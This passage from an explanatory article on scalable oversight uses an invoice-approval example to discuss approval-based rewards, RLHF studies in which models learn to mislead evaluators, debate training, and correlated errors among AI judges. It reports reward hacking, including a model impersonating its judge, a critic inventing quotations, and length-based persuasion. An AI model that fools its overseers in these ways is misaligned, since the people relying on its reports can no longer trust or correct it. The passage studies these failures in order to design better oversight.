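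If the company instead rewards the agent for each approval, correct proposals still earn more reward on average, because clerks approve 95% of correct payments and 60% of wrong ones. But if a particular forgery leads clerks to approve the attacker's account 97% of the time, training would teach the agent to propose that account. The agent could also earn more approvals by learning to make its wrong proposals more persuasive.

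Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong approvals do more harm in training than wrong rejections, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward from good answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) similarly warns that, in consultancy, training on a weak judge's verdicts may amplify the consultant's mistakes.

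### Whether training teaches models to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the models tested no better at answering questions about stories or writing programs, but better at convincing people that their work was correct. People had 3 to 10 minutes for each judgement. The rate at which they approved wrong work rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

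Later work has cast doubt on the size of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that gave the rewards wasn't given the stories at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was.

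They repeated one of the experiments with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment, so they haven't shown that the whole result was wrong. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The flaw they found matters for approval screens too, because a clerk who sees only the agent's summary is in much the same position as the model that never saw the story.

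More recently, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model deciding which answers to reward. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the model began to fool the judge.

With no critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in text it inserted into its answers, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. The judge's reports shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

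Kenton and colleagues then also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained the model on the right answers. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which may be the larger benefit, since developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

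However, the critic also learned tricks. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. Instructions to be honest didn't change what it learned, because the reward for winning had a stronger effect. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

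These results come from mathematics, with AIs as judges. People might be harder to fool in some ways, but they also have fixed weaknesses that a model could discover over many rounds of training.

### Why a second AI may add almost nothing

Debates and critiques both depend on the second AI knowing something that the first one missed or left out. Suppose a clerk has read the bank notice and, as before, thinks there is an 80% chance that the change is genuine. One helper reads the same notice. It agrees that the change is genuine for 95% of genuine changes, but also for 90% of forged ones. Another helper asks the receiving bank whose account it is, and the bank names the supplier for 95% of genuine changes and 5% of forged ones. These rates are invented. The table shows how confident the clerk should then be that the change is genuine.

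| Helper | If it supports the change | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the same notice | 81% | 67% |
| Asks the receiving bank | 99% | 17% |

The first helper's agreement raises the probability that the notice is genuine by one percentage point. Even if the helper is an excellent model, it would have been almost as likely to agree if the notice were a good forgery.

Adding more copies of it would hardly help. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the relevant formula. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their combined error is

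ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

When judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and five judges cut the variance to a fifth. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between copies of one model, Qwen3, on a test of judging AI answers. At 0.95, five copies reduce the variance only as much as about 1.04 independent judges would. Copies of another model, MiniMax, had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, so five of them are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges.

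Different models can share errors too. In *SLMJury*, the best three-model panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no reliable gain from panels over the best single judge.

Even complete agreement among models can be weak evidence. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis in which twelve models compared pairs of chatbot answers. When all twelve preferred the same answer, the person who had voted on that pair agreed only 60.6% of the time. The votes were preferences, so the person wasn't necessarily right, but the models clearly shared something that the people didn't.

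This problem is unsolved for scalable oversight in general. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing methods such as debate may fail on hard-to-supervise tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

### Making a helper more independent

The most important change is to give the helper different sources from the agent's, such as the company's contract records instead of the supplier's website. If the helper has to read some of the same material as the agent, its conclusions need the same source labels as those on the approval screen.

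Like a clerk who judges first, the helper should also give its own answer before seeing the agent's answer or a question that reveals it. GPT-4's research guidance in Recchia and colleagues' experiment didn't meet this requirement, because GPT-4 wrote the guidance to help people check an answer it had already given.

Helpers should also give their answers before they see one another's. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges give individual verdicts on a debate, then discuss it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

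A helper AI that reads the forged notice itself also needs outside evidence, such as the receiving bank's answer. The question about the parent company is harder, but the clerk can still check parts of it this way. If the parent company is entitled to collect the payments, the supplier's lawyers should be able to confirm it. The clerk can also check the key clauses against the company's own signed copies rather than rely on either AI's quotations.

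The company can use planted attacks to test the helper's independence, just as it tests a clerk's, because the shared-failure formula also applies to two AIs. If the helper approves 170 of the 200 payments on which a forgery fooled the agent, the clerk learns very little from its approval about whether a bank notice is forged, even if the helper is very good at catching mistyped account numbers.
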